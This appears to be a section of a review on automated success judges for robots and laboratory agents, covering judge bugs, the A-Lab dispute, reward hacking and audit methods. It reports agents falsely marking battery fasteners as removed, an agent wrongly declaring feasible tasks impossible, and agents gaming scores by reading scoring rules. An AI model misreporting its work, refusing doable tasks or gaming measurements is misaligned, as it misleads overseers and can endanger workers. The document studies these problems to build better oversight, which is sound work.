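Some judges are much more accurate. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, the judge in a system called Thea was right at 84 of 90 checkpoints (93.3 percent), and all its errors were false successes. Another judge, RoboJev, had a balanced accuracy of 95.2 percent on a robot arm in a setting that also appeared in its training data. On robots and laboratories outside that data, it did slightly worse than the model it was built from. A judge that was right 95.2 percent of the time would still give about 650 wrong verdicts in a shift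 of 13,600 trials.

### Judges written as programs

A judge program that reads positions directly from a simulator does not have to interpret a video, but it can test for the wrong thing. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, found 22 bugs in seven simulation benchmarks. In one case, the robot was told to turn on a stove, but the judge counted the task as a success only if the stove was off. On another task, repairs raised one policy's success rate by 52.8 percentage points and moved it from last place to first. The paper lists overly lenient judges among four design limitations, which it counts separately from the bugs. One such judge recorded a success when a robot knocked a bottle off a table and the bottle happened to roll into the target area.

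*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked only at success judges. It found 61 faults in three benchmarks with 142 tasks; 40 let unfinished work pass and 21 rejected work that followed the instruction. Several judges checked whether the software had ordered the gripper to open, not whether the gripper had let go. One of these passed a robot that was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm above its stand. On a bell-ringing task, one policy's success rate fell from 95 to 20 percent under the repaired judge, because the gripper had often stopped above the bell without touching it.

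Across whole benchmarks, the repairs changed at most 9.1 percent of the verdicts on any one policy and did not change how the policies ranked. Flawed judges, like flawed simulators, can therefore be good enough to rank policies but not to approve one.

### False reports from the agent

An agent can also report work it has not done. In *RAPID*, Allen, Conway and colleagues (2026) asked language-model agents to remove the last five fasteners from the cover of an electric-car battery, using a robot arm with a powered wrench, and to update a list of removed parts. In one setting, the agents first had to find the right command among about 40 robot services. They failed in 13 of 30 trials, and in 11 of those they marked all five fasteners as removed when the robot had removed one or none.

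All 11 false reports came from two small models that ran on a local computer. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, made the opposite mistake twice by removing all five fasteners and recording none. The false reports are a poor guide to what larger models would do, but a wrong entry could cause harm. A worker or second robot that trusted the list might try to lift a cover that was still attached. The team had discharged the battery, but it normally operates at 800 volts.

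Agents can also be too pessimistic. *Skeptic* (2026) examined a robot coding agent that declared an average of 21 tasks impossible in each round of practice and was wrong about 19.5 of them. In one case, the robot's hand hit a surface on its way to a bowl and closed on air, and the agent concluded that grasping the bowl that way was impossible. When the software logged that the hand had stopped against a surface, the agent approached from another direction and succeeded. Such false claims waste data and could lead a laboratory to abandon a safe method.

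### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute over an automated laboratory's results concerns A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products with X-rays. Every crystal scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern, and software uses the pattern to decide whether the intended compound has formed. In November 2023, the team reported in *Nature* that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

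Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues re-examined A-Lab's results and concluded in 2024 that it had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. They also judged that two thirds of the reported successes were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. A-Lab's predictions were based on the assumption that each element occupies its own positions.

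Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and defended the claim that the lab had made the compounds. He and his critics agreed that an expert could analyse the patterns better than the software had, but they did not settle how many of the compounds were new.

The critics alleged mistakes, not an attempt to inflate the score. Such mistakes matter for safety as well as science, because a laboratory that misidentifies its products may store and handle them with the wrong precautions.

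### How training enlarges a blind spot

A judge's errors become more serious when a robot learns from the judge's verdicts. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, an AI model that estimates the probability of success from eight images of each trial. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also added 10.9 points to the share of trials that failed because the robot opened the wrong drawer.

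This happened in four steps:

1. Before training, 17 percent of trials succeeded, 14 percent opened the wrong drawer and 69 percent failed in other ways, usually without achieving much.
2. Robometer gave the successes an average score of 0.64 and the wrong-drawer trials 0.61. The average over all trials was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures.
3. Training made behaviour that scored above the average more common and behaviour that scored below it rarer.
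4. Opening either drawer scored well above the average, so both outcomes replaced the low-scoring failures.

Luo and colleagues describe the third step with a standard formula:

new share ∝ old share × e^(score ÷ β)

The number β controls how far the policy may move from its starting point. If β is 0.5 and every trial gets the average score for its outcome, the formula predicts that successes rise to 30 percent and wrong-drawer trials to 23 percent. In the experiment, they rose to 27 and 25 percent. For wrong-drawer trials to become more common, the judge only has to score them above the robot's typical attempt, even if it scores successes higher.

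Two common checks would have missed the problem, because the success rate rose and Robometer seemed accurate. Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85 percent of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. The overall figure was still high because most failures were of other kinds.

When Luo and colleagues used the simulator's own record of the drawers as the reward, the success rate rose by 13.9 points. The rate of wrong-drawer trials rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. On a physical arm, the original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8 percent of trials, compared with 24 percent after training with Robometer and 10 percent after training with the simulator's record. Opening the wrong drawer can do more damage than opening none, because a robot in a chemical store, for example,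 could pick up the wrong bottle.

An imperfect judge can still be useful for training. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that a judge called RoboReward helped raise a physical robot arm's success rate at picking up and placing objects from 5 to 50 percent, though rewards from people raised it to 75 percent. But when Luo and colleagues used RoboReward for their task, it increased wrong-drawer trials.

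### False successes in the training data

False successes also cause harm when a later policy simply imitates the trials that a judge has passed. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 23 percent of failures and wrongly rejects 23 percent of successes, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The effect depends on how good the robot already is:

| Result of 1,000 trials | Robot that succeeds 90% of the time | Robot that succeeds 20% of the time |
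|---|---|---|
| True successes that pass | 693 | 154 |
| Failures that pass | 23 | 184 |
| Reported success rate | 71.6% | 33.8% |
| Share of passed trials that are failures | 3% | 54% |

The same judge therefore does little harm when the robot is skilled at the task and a lot of harm when it is unskilled. Exploring agents try tasks that their robots cannot yet do, so they are often in the second situation.

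An agent can also store a false success as knowledge. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a simulated run in the SEAR benchmark in which an agent built its own judge and calibrated it on 16 attempts. The judge later recorded 699 successes, 91 percent of which were false. Each verdict ended the attempt, and the agent saved the verdicts in its memory as facts. That run scored 4.6 percent, and two others with the same set-up scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent.

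### Honest error and gaming the score

A judge makes an honest error when it misreads a trial, for example because the camera cannot show whether a peg is in its hole. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a weakness in the measurement without achieving the goal. Training can produce reward hacking without any plan to cheat, as in the drawer experiment, but an agent that designs and reports its own experiments can also hack its reward while it works. The difference matters for oversight because a better camera may correct a misreading, but an agent that games the score may find a weakness in the new measurement too.

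In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 38 research tasks, with instructions that neither encouraged nor forbade gaming the score. The models gamed the score in 30.5 percent of attempts at open-ended research tasks and 2.9 percent of attempts at narrow tasks that required a specific piece of software. Every model did it on at least three tasks. The type of task explained much more of the variation than the choice of model, so switching models may help less than narrowing what the agent controls.

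All 38 tasks were done on computers, so 30.5 percent is not an estimate for robots or chemistry. Physical work might make gaming harder, since an agent cannot change the weight of the water in a glass by editing a file. But the agent may control the program that reads the scale, and because physical trials are slow, gaming the score may be much quicker than improving the result. These are inferences, and the rate in physical laboratories is unknown.

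The closest evidence from robotics comes from simulated tasks whose scoring rules disagreed with their instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a study in which one agent could read the scoring rules, while another learned only whether each attempt had passed. Under those rules, skills from the first agent succeeded in 51.6 percent of test attempts and skills from the second in 27.8 percent. When the researchers rescored the same attempts according to the instructions, the success rates were 45.0 and 47.2 percent, so reading the rules had raised the first agent's score without making its skills better at the instructed tasks.

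### Measurements that the agent cannot edit

That study supports hiding the scoring rules from the agent, since the agent that could not read them did the work equally well. Huang and colleagues recommend that agents have no control over the measurements used to judge them, and that someone else recalculate the results. ENPIRE's locked judges partly satisfy the first recommendation, but an agent wrote them, so they may contain the same misunderstandings as its later work.

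A second safeguard is to record a step as complete only after a measurement confirms it. When Allen and colleagues gave their agents a single ready-made command for removing a fastener, all 30 trials succeeded and the list was correct each time. They attribute this to software that updates the list only after confirming the physical work. But the new command also meant the agents didn't have to search through the robot's services, so it is unclear how much the confirmation contributed. Even with no failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent.

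*Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, also requires physical confirmation. It counts an object as placed only when the robot has released it and it rests stably on a support. It separately records whether the robot chose the right object, because some policies moved the wrong weight onto a scale.

Independent sensors could detect what cameras miss. A switch on each drawer would show which one had opened, and a force sensor might detect whether a peg was in place. Some FailBench recordings include force or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues tested the judges only on images, so their results do not show how much such sensors would help. A sensor is independent only if the agent cannot alter its readings or decide when to record them.

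A separate reviewer can also catch an agent's mistakes. Song and colleagues had one agent search for faults in success judges, then had another model check the images without seeing the code. This reviewer rejected about two thirds of the 183 faults that the first agent had counted as confirmed. People then checked 50 of the rejected cases and agreed with the reviewer each time.

For the drawer problem, Luo and colleagues developed a test that a team can run before training. People or a simulator label several hundred attempts by the untrained robot, and the team checks whether any wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. The test correctly predicted the outcome of all nine experiments, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. They also found a fix for training in simulation. Before scoring a trial, the software puts every object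 that the instruction does not mention back in its original place and redraws the images. This removed the increase in wrong-drawer trials without reducing success. Both methods work only for a type of failure that someone has already thought of.

Audits by people can find other types. If a team checks a random sample of trials, it can estimate how often the judge passes successes and failures, then correct the reported rate:

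true success rate = (reported rate − share of failures passed) ÷ (share of successes passed − share of failures passed)

For the beginner robot in the table, this gives (0.338 − 0.23) ÷ (0.77 − 0.23) = 0.20, the true rate. The correction works for the overall success rate but doesn't show which trials the judge got wrong. Auditors also need a precise definition of success. In a study cited by *When the World Is the Test Suite*, three people reviewed 30 computer-generated tasks, and their acceptance rates were 80, 63 and 41 percent.

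The estimate can go out of date as the robot learns. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes another study, in which engineers improved a simulated robot's control program so that it left an object hanging over a tray much less often. But the AI judge passed 50 percent of the remaining failures, up from 31 percent, because more of them were now in positions it misjudged. A team would therefore need a new sample after each major change to the control program.

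Random samples also usually miss rare accidents. Checking a sample of 100 trials at two minutes each takes more than three hours. If one trial in 10,000 causes harm that the judge fails to report, that sample has about a 1 percent chance of including such a trial. Auditors have a better chance if they also examine every trial with an unusual force, temperature or sound, as long as the agent did not choose which readings to keep.
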